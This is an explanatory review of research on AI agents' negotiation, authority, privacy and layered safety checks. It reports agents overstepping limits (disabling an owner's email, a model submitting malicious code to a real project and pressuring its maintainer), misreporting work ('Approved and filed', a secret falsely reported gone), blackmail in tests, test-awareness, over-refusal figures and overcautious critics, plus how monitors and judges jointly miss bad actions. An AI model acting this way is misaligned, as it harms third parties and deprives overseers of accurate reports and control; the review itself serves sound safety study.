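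Agents did better at scheduling, though two of Microsoft's findings are hard to reconcile. Microsoft reports that average outcomes were below the midpoint, but also that Gemini 3 Flash reached at least the midpoint, with good diligence, in 90% of tasks. The figures may come from different prompts. Each agent received a score for every time slot at the start, so even the agents that did badly had been told what the user wanted. The benchmark also rewards an agent for taking as much as it can, though Microsoft concedes that a compromise may serve the user better when the other person is, for example, a senior executive.

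The buyer's agent did not know the seller's lowest price, so its poor deals could reflect bad inference or bad tactics. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, separated these explanations by telling agents what the other side wanted. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. Each party's outcome ranged from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal. Each condition had 100 trials.

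When only the seller learned the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average outcome rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. Judging by the standard errors, the buyer's gain is probably real, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the information. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, without getting enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

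Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down what they would give and what they would ask for before each offer. This did not make deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. These agents did act on their beliefs about the other side, but in ways that benefited the other side. That would be a serious fault in an agent that represents a seller, though acceptable in one whose job is to please customers.

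### Vague, indirect and emotional messages

An agent can also misread what people say. In *Social Veil*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one agent communicate badly while its partner tried to reach a goal. The first agent could speak vaguely, hint at things in a way that someone from another culture might misread, or let emotion crowd out the facts. For example, "We'll think about it" can be a polite refusal, but an airline agent might take it as a request to hold the seat.

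Across four small, older models, goal scores fell by 20–30% and mutual understanding scores by about half. When the other agent was vague, GPT-4o-mini's goal score fell from 7.60 to 5.61 out of 10, and its mutual understanding score from 4.56 to 1.76 out of 5. GPT-4o gave the scores, which agreed well with human ratings. An agent can therefore achieve much of its goal while the two sides disagree about what they have settled, which a test of task success alone would miss.

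Telling the models to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase hardly helped. When the other agent spoke vaguely, Qwen2.5-7B's score for mutual understanding went from 1.91 to 1.90, and training on successful conversations raised it only to 2.15, far below the 4.45 it reached in ordinary conversation. But the vague agent was told to keep causing confusion, for example by withholding confirmation, whereas a real customer who is vague at first will usually answer a direct question.

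### When the other party is also an agent

Personal agents increasingly deal with agents that work for someone else and have their own information. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with such agents, which used recent models in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agents, each with its own documents and permissions, worked on tasks involving, for example, legal files, security incidents and contract negotiations. The researchers sorted the failures into 20 types in four groups.

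| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding and using other agents | An agent that could fetch web pages with a script said it had no web access, because its browser tool was off |
| Keeping a shared picture | A legal agent listed an expert's report as "not provided", though an agent it had never contacted held it |
| Checking claims | A shopping agent saw that warehouse records contradicted the merchant's claim of an 18-day wait, and gave up the purchase anyway |
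| Conduct | An agent reported a contract as "Approved and filed" when its lead could find no record of approval |

Many of these agents failed to consider what the others might know. They could see a directory of other agents, but whether they contacted anyone depended mostly on whether they were told in the task that another agent had the missing documents. An operator who tests a team only with tasks that include this hint would not discover the problem.

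Agents also trusted each other's statements. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent reopened a document or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, although some agents repeated calculations. When one agent wrongly said it had no access, the others accepted this and no agent tried again. This trust is riskier when the other agent works for a competitor, because the competitor may have a reason to mislead.

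Many of these failures did not show up in scores for the final result. In a dispute over a service outage, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks, even though the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements could have been made better for at least one side without being made worse for the other. Automated tagging identified many of the failures, and people checked the most important ones, so the study is better evidence of which failures occur than of how often they occur.

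Agents did verify claims when the system forced them to, such as when a program compared two results and rejected a mismatch. An operator could add a similar fixed rule, such as one that blocks any report of a missing document until the agent has asked every other agent in the directory.

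## Judging who may give orders and who may be told what

An agent has to judge separately whose instructions to follow and who may receive which information. Suppose the airline agent also reads email. A passenger's assistant writes to move her flight, and her travelling companion writes to ask when she lands. The assistant may have authority to change the trip without being entitled to know that it is for medical treatment, and the companion may be entitled to the arrival time but have no say over the flight. A program can enforce part of this, such as a list of accounts that may change a booking, but the rest depends on how the people are related and what they expect of each other.

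### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed these judgements in six live agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory and software tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. Each agent had its own virtual machine with permanent storage, and could use email and the chat service Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary correspondents and sometimes trying to break them. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it. Everyone else was a non-owner, with no authority over it.

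The eleven case studies describe several kinds of failure. Agents ran file commands for people with no connection to the agents' owners, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One agent disabled its owner's email client to protect a non-owner's secret, then reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. After publishing some researchers' names without their consent, the same agent offered larger and larger concessions to make amends, and finally agreed to leave the server. It also said it would reply only by email, but posted that reply in a public channel.

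Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, so the cases give no failure rates. The setting also made failures more likely. According to OpenClaw's security guidance, its agents are not meant to serve several users at once, and these agents had no restrictions on their tools. Tighter permissions would probably have prevented some of the damage.

The agents also refused some requests. One would not forge the sender of an email, and another would not alter stored messages, despite repeated attempts at persuasion. Two agents rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Their way of checking this claim was unreliable, because they asked the owner's chat account, which was one of the accounts the impostor had supposedly taken over. If the claim had been true, the impostor would have answered,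 and the real owner would have had no way to convince the agents.

### Models of owners and stakeholders

*Agents of Chaos* attributes many of these failures to the lack of a stakeholder model, a representation of whom the agent serves, whom it deals with, whom its actions might affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. OpenClaw's instructions name the owner, but the language model receives instructions and ordinary text in the same stream of tokens and can't verify who wrote what.

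The scaffold can attach a verified account to each message, which would stop a stranger from posing as the owner, but the agent would still need a way to decide which requests from non-owners to grant. Most owners, for example, would want it to answer a colleague's question about a meeting time. At the airline, a stakeholder model might record that the passenger can change her own trip, that her assistant can change the flight but not see the medical note, and that the agent should treat a hotel's email as information and never as an instruction.

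The agents also lacked what Shapira and colleagues call a self-model, an awareness of their own limits. Some turned a brief request into a background process with no end date and reported success. On a six-level scale of autonomy, the agents took actions suited to level 4 but had only a level 2 understanding. An agent at level 3 would recognize when a task was beyond it and hand it over to a person. These agents constantly asked their owners for detailed instructions on routine matters, even after being told to work independently, but did not defer at the steps where doing so would have prevented harm.

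This diagnosis fits the cases, but the study did not compare agents with and without a stakeholder model. Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to fix some of the failures. They consider others more fundamental, including agents' inability to separate instructions from data and their failure to track which channels other people can see.

### Contextual integrity

Most researchers who study who may be told what start from contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, the norms of the setting where someone shares information continue to apply to it, and privacy is breached when the information moves in a way those norms don't allow. In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), a patient may expect a doctor to receive her medical data but not expect a bank's loan officer to receive it. The data is the same in both cases, so a list of "sensitive"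 facts can't determine who may receive it.

The theory describes any movement of information by five fields, which *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists as the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle, or the condition on which it may pass. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, turned these fields into a check called PrivacyChecker, which works within a single prompt:

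1. The model lists every piece of information that its planned message would pass on, and fills in the five fields for each.
2. For each one, it answers yes or no to whether sharing is appropriate, with a short reason.
3. It writes the message, leaving out anything marked "no" or replacing it with something less specific.

An operator can add guidelines to the prompt, such as a company's own privacy policy.

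*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows the purpose of the check. A recruiter asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent found a background-check record among the recruiter's files and included it. The version of that email below uses invented details. Throughout, the sender field is the recruiter, the recipient field is the hiring manager and the subject field is the candidate.

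| Type of information | Condition of sharing | Appropriate? | In the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview time | To arrange the interview | Yes | "Tuesday at 2 p.m." |
| Background-check record | For staff who handle the checks | No | Left out |
| Medical appointment on Monday | To explain an absence to the recruiter | No | "Not available on Monday" |

If the recipient were the person who reviews background checks, the second answer would be yes. The medical appointment is the hardest item because the manager needs part of it. Agents seem to withhold irrelevant information more reliably than information that looks useful. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed different kinds of inappropriate information in workplace tasks. The model disclosed 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, 35.7% of private details attached to a fact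 it needed, and 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant but should have had no bearing on the decision.

### How much a check reduces leaks

Wang and colleagues tested PrivacyChecker on 493 cases from *PrivacyLens* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent has already gathered information and must take a final action, such as sending an email. The leak rate is the share of cases in which that action reveals something sensitive. Another model rates the action's helpfulness from 0 to 3. The agents tested without PrivacyChecker already had a general instruction to respect privacy.

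| Model | Leak rate without check | Leak rate with check | Helpfulness without check | Helpfulness with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4.5 | 29.4% | 9.6% | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extended reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68 | 2.65 |

An agent can avoid leaks by sending nothing, so the benchmark also has an adjusted leak rate that counts only helpful actions. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this rate as a way to compensate for such refusals. The check lowered GPT-4o's adjusted rate from 33.6% to 9.2%, so it reduced leaks even among helpful actions.

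Wang and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as minimal. But among their eight model versions, the ones whose leaks fell most generally lost the most helpfulness, which suggests that leaks fell partly because the models gave less information overall.

Gupta and colleagues found a larger drawback in a newer test, which tried PrivacyChecker with GPT-5.6 Sol on 265 scenarios in which several employees share an agent. Every task can be completed without revealing anything inappropriate. The check cut the share of inappropriate facts disclosed from 24.8% to about 6%, counting a fact as disclosed if it appeared in any of three runs. But it also cut the share of necessary facts that the agent gathered from 97.0% to 77.9%. The two studies' results may differ because they measure different things. An email about a schedule change can seem helpful even if it omits the new gate, but the omission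 lowers the count of necessary facts.

Dividing the data among several agents so that each saw only its own user's information also reduced disclosure, but these agents missed more of the information they needed. Giving them a shared memory restored some of that information, but it also moved many of the leaks into the memory, where other employees' agents could read them.

A plain instruction sometimes works well. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a simple privacy-aware prompt reduced average leakage to 5.12%, far less than remained with a similar instruction on PrivacyLens. *PrivacyBench* also treats excessive secrecy as a failure, because an agent has to share some information to do its job, such as telling a companion when a flight lands.

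Checks that examine each stated fact can miss private facts that a reader could infer. *InferPriv* (2026) gave agents' replies to a model playing a curious recipient, and found that the recipient inferred private facts from indirect cues substantially more often than the agents stated them. A privacy prompt reduced both kinds of leak, but the recipient still inferred some private facts. In the recruiter's email, for example, writing "not available on Mondays until March" instead of "not available on Monday" might suggest a course of treatment.

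### Leaks by current agents without a check

Guo and colleagues tested 12 agents, built from eight recent models and four frameworks, on 936 tasks involving email, documents, calendars and similar applications. The agents completed 94% to 99% of the tasks but often gave information to the wrong people. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. These rates are much higher than an operator should expect from everyday work, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had made another agent leak and worded the requests to invite oversharing.

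The framework also affected leakage. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. On average, the 12 agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The agents seem to protect conventionally secret information better than information that is private only in context, which is the kind contextual integrity was meant to cover.

Claude Sonnet 5 leaked private information in 49.4% of tasks on the first run and in 68.7% on at least one of five runs. If every task had a 49.4% chance of a leak on each run, the second figure would be about 97%. Most of the leaks must therefore come from tasks on which the agent leaks regularly, and a smaller share from tasks on which it leaks only occasionally. Even so, a single run without a leak is weak evidence that the agent will keep the same information private next time.

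In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) found similar behaviour in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, for example by picking up private items shown next to the one they needed.

### Judging correctly and acting otherwise

An agent can identify information as private and still share it. When Wang and colleagues asked a model directly, it classified the private information in PrivacyLens as sensitive 98.0% of the time, but when it had to act, it leaked such information in 33.1% of cases. Its written reasoning dealt almost entirely with completing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

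PrivacyChecker puts the judgement into the same prompt as the action, which reduces leaks but does not prevent them all. Of the 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1, 18 occurred because the model misjudged the information as shareable. In another 11, the model judged correctly but included the information anyway. Leak rates also rose when models made the judgement without writing it out, from 8.3% to 11.4% for GPT-4o and from 15.9% to 30.6% for Qwen3-14B.

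An agent's actions can reveal a fact that it never states. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that browse websites after learning something private about their user. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but in 784 of them (56.7%) it revealed the fact anyway. One agent noted that it was not telling a new site about the user's subscription, then opened the help page for that subscription.

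The most serious example comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

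Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then examined whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the agent relies on in long tasks. These indicated, for example, that the maintainer was a real human unconnected with the test. From the same point, they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

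With about four additions, the model's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. With all 16, it still attacked in every observed run. It usually stopped only when they also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. Still, an explicit prohibition changed the model's behavior far more than facts about the person it would harm. An operator should therefore not assume that an agent that can state such facts will act on them.

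Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly because it more often suspected a test of its conduct.

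The models' reasoning suggests how the gap arises. They considered the possibility of real harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred this from a file in the project that contained instructions for a coding agent, though a human who uses such an agent would have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured continuing. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training to complete tasks causes it, but had too little information about the training to test that.

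They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

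GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognized the exercise as a test far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether that explained the better results. When Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

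All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, where an agent has some reason to expect simulated targets. An airline agent has no such reason to treat a passenger as fictional. But the privacy studies found that agents' actions did not match their judgements in ordinary office work, so the problem is not limited to unusual tests.

A scaffold could use the better judgement by asking the question in a separate call and blocking the action if the answer is "harmful". Whether this works would depend on what the separate call contains. Mythos 5 needed several added facts before it usually answered correctly, and it gave invalid reasons in its direct answers too. A reviewer that relied on the agent's own account of the situation could accept the same excuse.

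### Disagreement over norms

An agent that always acted on its judgement would still need a standard to judge by, and people don't fully agree on one. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 599 people on agents' messages in privacy-sensitive situations. Two people who assessed the same message agreed 78.4% of the time on whether it leaked sensitive information. Chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, so people share many norms, but an agent that matched one person's view perfectly would still seem wrong to another in about a fifth of these cases.

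Some of that disagreement is probably error, because the annotators saw the messages and a short story but not the full record behind them. Tamber and colleagues also chose difficult cases, keeping only situations in which models had leaked. But specialists disagree too: when Gupta and colleagues had IT experts review labels for workplace scenarios, the experts agreed with 86.5% of the labels on whether a fact was appropriate for the task and 80.6% of those on which employees could see it.

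Benchmarks can hide disagreement about what is appropriate to share by leaving out contested cases. Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each item from three standpoints (strict about privacy, pragmatic and unconcerned) and kept only items that all three considered inappropriate to share. This makes their leak counts harder to dispute, but an agent could score perfectly and still offend many users over matters people disagree about.

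PrivacyLens covers only general norms in the United States, and it notes that privacy concerns vary between individuals and cultures. They also vary between workplaces. A shared calendar entry that says "dentist" is a courtesy to colleagues in one office and a breach of confidence in another, so a single standard built into a model through training can't be right in both.

An operator can write local norms into the check, but there is little evidence yet on how well that works. When Wang and colleagues added a guideline based on general privacy principles and US law, GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 8.3% to 7.3%, and Qwen3-14B's stayed at 15.9%. The test reflects US norms, so it can't show whether a guideline would adapt an agent to another country. For some contested information, the agent could ask the person concerned. If the airline asks passengers at booking whom it may tell about changes,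 it no longer has to guess what they would accept, and a program can enforce their answers.

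## Using the three checks together

An agent that uses all three checks needs an order for them, because they differ greatly in cost. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a coded check takes microseconds, while a judging model takes seconds and uses tokens. One sensible order for a single agent is this:

1. The scaffold applies the fixed rules to the proposed call and returns it to the agent if any rule rejects it.
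2. If the call only reads, the scaffold runs it. A message to another person counts as a write action, because nobody can take back what it reveals.
3. For a write action, a second model judges what the rules can't, such as whether the user authorized the action, whom else it affects and who may receive the information.
4. The uncertainty gate compares the agent's confidence with a threshold, which is higher if the action can't be undone.

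*HASTE* (2026) gives pseudocode for the first three steps in the same order, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) also sends only write actions to its judging model. The gate comes last because there is no point in sampling ten proposals for a call the rules forbid, or asking a customer to confirm that call.

Some rules need both code and judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Using a model to compare the dates wastes a call, while using code to decide what is material can miss violations without warning in every agent that uses the rule.

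The checks can also disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a rejection by code override a model's approval, and never the reverse. This stops a persuasive conversation from cancelling a rule. But it also means the model can't overrule a faulty rule that blocks an acceptable action, so the agent needs a way to pass disputed cases to a person.

### One request through the checks

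Suppose a customer writes, "Something has come up, so please move Friday's flight to Saturday." The booking covers her and a colleague. The fare allows changes for an $85 fee, which the airline accepts only by card. On Saturday there are flights at 9.40 and 18.15.

The agent looks up the booking and the flights, and the scaffold runs both calls because they only read data. The agent then proposes moving both passengers to the 9.40 flight and charging the fee to a travel voucher. A fixed rule compares the payment type with the policy and rejects the call.

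The agent switches to the customer's card, and the new call satisfies the rules. The second model blocks the call because the colleague has not written. When the agent asks, the customer replies that only she is moving, so the agent proposes splitting the booking and putting her on the 9.40.

This is a different call, so it goes through the rules and the second model again, and both allow it. The scaffold then samples ten proposals, of which six choose the 9.40 and four the 18.15. The airline can't guarantee that it can restore a released seat, so the gate requires near certainty and holds the call. The customer says she wants the morning flight, all ten new samples agree, and the scaffold makes the change. If she could have reversed the change for free, the threshold might have been low enough to let the first choice through.

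### Adding up false stops and misses

In a run of 50 actions, three checks make 150 decisions. If each check wrongly stops 1% of correct actions and their errors are independent, the chance of a run without a false stop is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. If the checks cover only write actions, and five of the 50 are writes, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. For 90% of runs to avoid a false stop when every action is checked, each check could wrongly stop only about 0.07% of correct actions. Some false stops only make the agent retry, but others can make it fail a task it would have completed.

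A bad action gets through only if every check misses it. Suppose one check misses 17% of bad actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test, and another misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action 3.4% of the time (0.17 × 0.20). If the second check misses everything the first one misses, it stops no additional bad actions, and the combined miss rate stays at 17%.

Overlap does, however, reduce false stops. If all three checks wrongly stop the same 1% of actions, about 60% of 50-action runs finish without a false stop, compared with about 22% if each check wrongly stops 1% independently.

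### Why checks make the same mistakes

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The checks were four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text.

| Pair of checks | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|
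| Fixed rules and one model | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 1.1% | 5.2% |

In these figures, an action counts as caught if a check referred it to a person. When Yang counted referrals as misses, 19 of the 560 bad actions got past all four models, and adding the fixed rules cut this to two. On that count, the median correlation between misses was 0.43 for two models and 0.01 for the rules and a model. If two checks miss 17% and 20% of bad actions, both miss about 10% of them when the correlation is 0.43 and about 3.6% when it is 0.01.

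Using a model from another company hardly helped, because DeepSeek's model shared mistakes with the other judges about as much as three Claude models did with each other.

Yang also developed the rules, and the actions come from the same project. The rules were not designed for cloud services and similar systems, and they missed 52.9% of bad actions in that part of the collection. On another team's set of risky code, every check missed most cases, and the rules' mistakes overlapped much more with the models' mistakes. Nobody tried to evade the checks in these tests, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matches.

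Models may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text. They should share the most mistakes when the agent and its checks use the same model. If that model wrongly takes "Friday" to mean this week, repeated samples will agree, and the same model acting as reviewer will probably accept the date. Two different models can also fail on the same case because it is hard for both. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how it is measured.

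Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

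effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.2 votes, and no number of further models with the same correlation could raise that above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

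In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Using more accurate judges may not reduce the overlap, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

Giving the checks different information is more promising. For example, the cancellation rule used the booking record, so a customer's lie about the booking time did not affect its result.

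A check's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to what it adds. Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any group of three models had missed. Operators therefore need to test the checks together. *From Debate to Decision* similarly proposes calibrating the confidence of a group of agents' final output, not of each agent separately. How the test counts referrals also matters. One judge in Yang's study missed 1.4% of bad actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, so its value depends on whether somebody reviews the referrals.

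### Removing one check at a time

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a combined check called JevAct, both whole and with parts removed. Before each write action, code checks the facts in the tool records, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the policy and the conversation, such as whether the user asked for a cancellation. The table shows GPT-4.1's success on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, each run once.

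| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No check | 50.0% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Questions only | 57.1% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |
| Every write action returned once, without checking it | 50.0% |

Most of the gain came from code. Adding the questions gained another four points, which is two tasks and could be chance. Asking GPT-4.1 to reconsider was not enough, and a repeated test with three runs per task gave a similar result. But for gpt-oss-120b, returning every write action once helped as much as the full check, so that model's gain may have come just from a second try.

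JevAct uses confidence in the opposite way to an uncertainty gate. When the policy requires a "yes", it counts an answer as a violation only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so the call goes through when the model is unsure. After two rejections, the next proposal runs unchecked. These choices limit false stops but would be risky for a cancellation that can't be reversed.

The full system also had mixed results across agents. The share of airline tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for two. On telecom tasks it rose for all eight agents tested, but this gain did not appear when a different model played the customer. Of 101 incorrect write actions in the development data, 42 passed every policy question because the questions covered the policy, not the details of the customer's request. An uncertainty gate might catch some of those, such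 as a permitted change to the wrong flight.

Task completion rates can miss the effect of a check. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), removing the code that approves actions left the completion rate unchanged, but the agent broke policy more often. It took forbidden actions to finish tasks even though the policy was in its instructions. Neither study measured the separate effects of fixed rules, social judgement and an uncertainty gate, so they don't show how much each adds to the other two.

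### Choosing among plans with CascadeGuard

Checks can also influence which action an agent proposes. *Suppressing echo cascades in language-model agents with multi-critic plan selection* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CascadeGuard, a system in which a language model writes eight candidate plans. Three small trained critics score each plan for usefulness, support from evidence and compliance with social norms. Norm violations include threats, deception, privacy breaches and breaking agreed rules. The system weighs the scores, picks a plan and sometimes has the model revise it.

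Cao and colleagues tested it on Overcooked-AI, a game in which players must coordinate to cook and serve dishes. Most of the methods they compared it with were allowed a similar number of model calls per decision.

| Method | Model calls per decision | Success | Runs with a norm violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 1.0 | 72.8% | 17.8% |
| Keyword rules and a safety classifier | 11.4 | 65.2% | 5.6% |
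| Eight plans, scored for usefulness only | 8.6 | 76.8% | 13.9% |
| Eight plans, chosen by GPT-4-turbo | 9.0 | 79.2% | 12.4% |
| Repeated self-checking | 9.0 | 81.4% | 9.6% |
| CascadeGuard | 8.6 | 89.4% | 4.3% |

Using the three checks together gives a gain of 12.6 points over usefulness alone at the same number of calls, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. But the comparison removes the norm and evidence critics together, so it doesn't show which one mattered. The gain over repeated self-checking is 8.0 points. The keyword rules prevented most violations but made the agent less successful than with no check.

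On dialogues that Cao and colleagues had not used for training or tuning, success rose from 64.3% with usefulness alone to 77.8%, and the share of runs with violations fell from 18.7% to 5.8%. In 100 other dialogues, human raters found CascadeGuard's agents more socially plausible (4.18 against 3.21 out of 5), but the difference in progress towards the goal was small enough to be due to chance.

CascadeGuard cost $2.79 per 1,000 decisions, about eight times as much as writing a single plan. Training the critics cost about $3,700 more. Each decision took only about 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.3 for a single plan, because the model can write the candidates in parallel. The critics also made some agents too cautious. When a partner in the cooking game asked, "Should I grab the onion?", the agent said it was unsure and would check, which took three steps.

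The experiments used models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may make fewer mistakes for the critics to correct. Nobody appears to have replicated the results. The system chooses the best of the plans it has, but that plan may not be good enough to carry out. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend involving a person in high-stakes cases when the evidence is still weak after revision.

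### Training the habits into the model

A developer can instead train a model to propose fewer bad actions, which avoids extra calls at every step. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training included a reward based on the model's uncertainty. Without that reward, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.5%, and the combined rate of making unsupported tool calls and wrongly answering without a tool rose from 22.9% to 30.5%.

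Such habits have to carry over to situations not covered in training. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that they have to carry over from a model answering questions to the same model running in an agent's scaffold.

The evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) describes efforts to stop Claude models blackmailing people in fictional dilemmas. Training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve results on a separate assessment. Training on stories of AIs behaving well, and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), did improve behaviour, although this material looked nothing like the tests. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment training adopted different values because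 they had first been trained on different documents.

Training can also improve one behavior while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow written principles. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After training, the rate was at most 1.4%. Lying on factual questions fell during the early stages of training but returned almost to its original rate after the last stage. In an agent test, two of the trained models sent confidential documents to an outside address in cases where the original model had declined. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such leaks happen.

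Trained caution also causes false stops. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) paired unsafe agent tasks with similar safe ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% of the unsafe tasks and wrongly refused 6% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4% and refused 16%, while Mistral Large 3 completed 58% and refused 32%.

An outside check doesn't depend on what the model has learned. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stacks blocks according to GPT-4's plans. A program approves only plans that follow the rules and reach the goal, so the robot never carries out an invalid plan, however often GPT-4 writes one. But such a check stops only violations that its rules can express. A trained habit might cover a case that nobody wrote a rule for, such as the colleague on the joint booking.

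Developers can combine training with outside checks, though the benefits may overlap. Suppose 400 of an agent's 10,000 proposed changes are wrong, and a check misses 17% of the wrong ones, or 68. If training halves the number of wrong proposals and the check still misses 17%, 34 get through. But if the 200 mistakes that training removes are all obvious ones that the check would have caught anyway, 68 still get through, and the check's miss rate rises to 34%. An operator who switches to a better-trained model therefore needs to measure the check's miss rate again.

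## What is known from agents in everyday use

Most of the results so far come from benchmarks, where researchers know the right outcome and can run the same task with and without a check. There are three kinds of evidence from agents doing real work. Usage records show how often agents stop and how often people step in, but rarely whether the work was right. Surveys of teams that run agents show which checks they use, but rely on the teams' own descriptions of their systems. Incident reports can show how a check failed, but not how often checks fail, because cases where a check worked are rarely reported.

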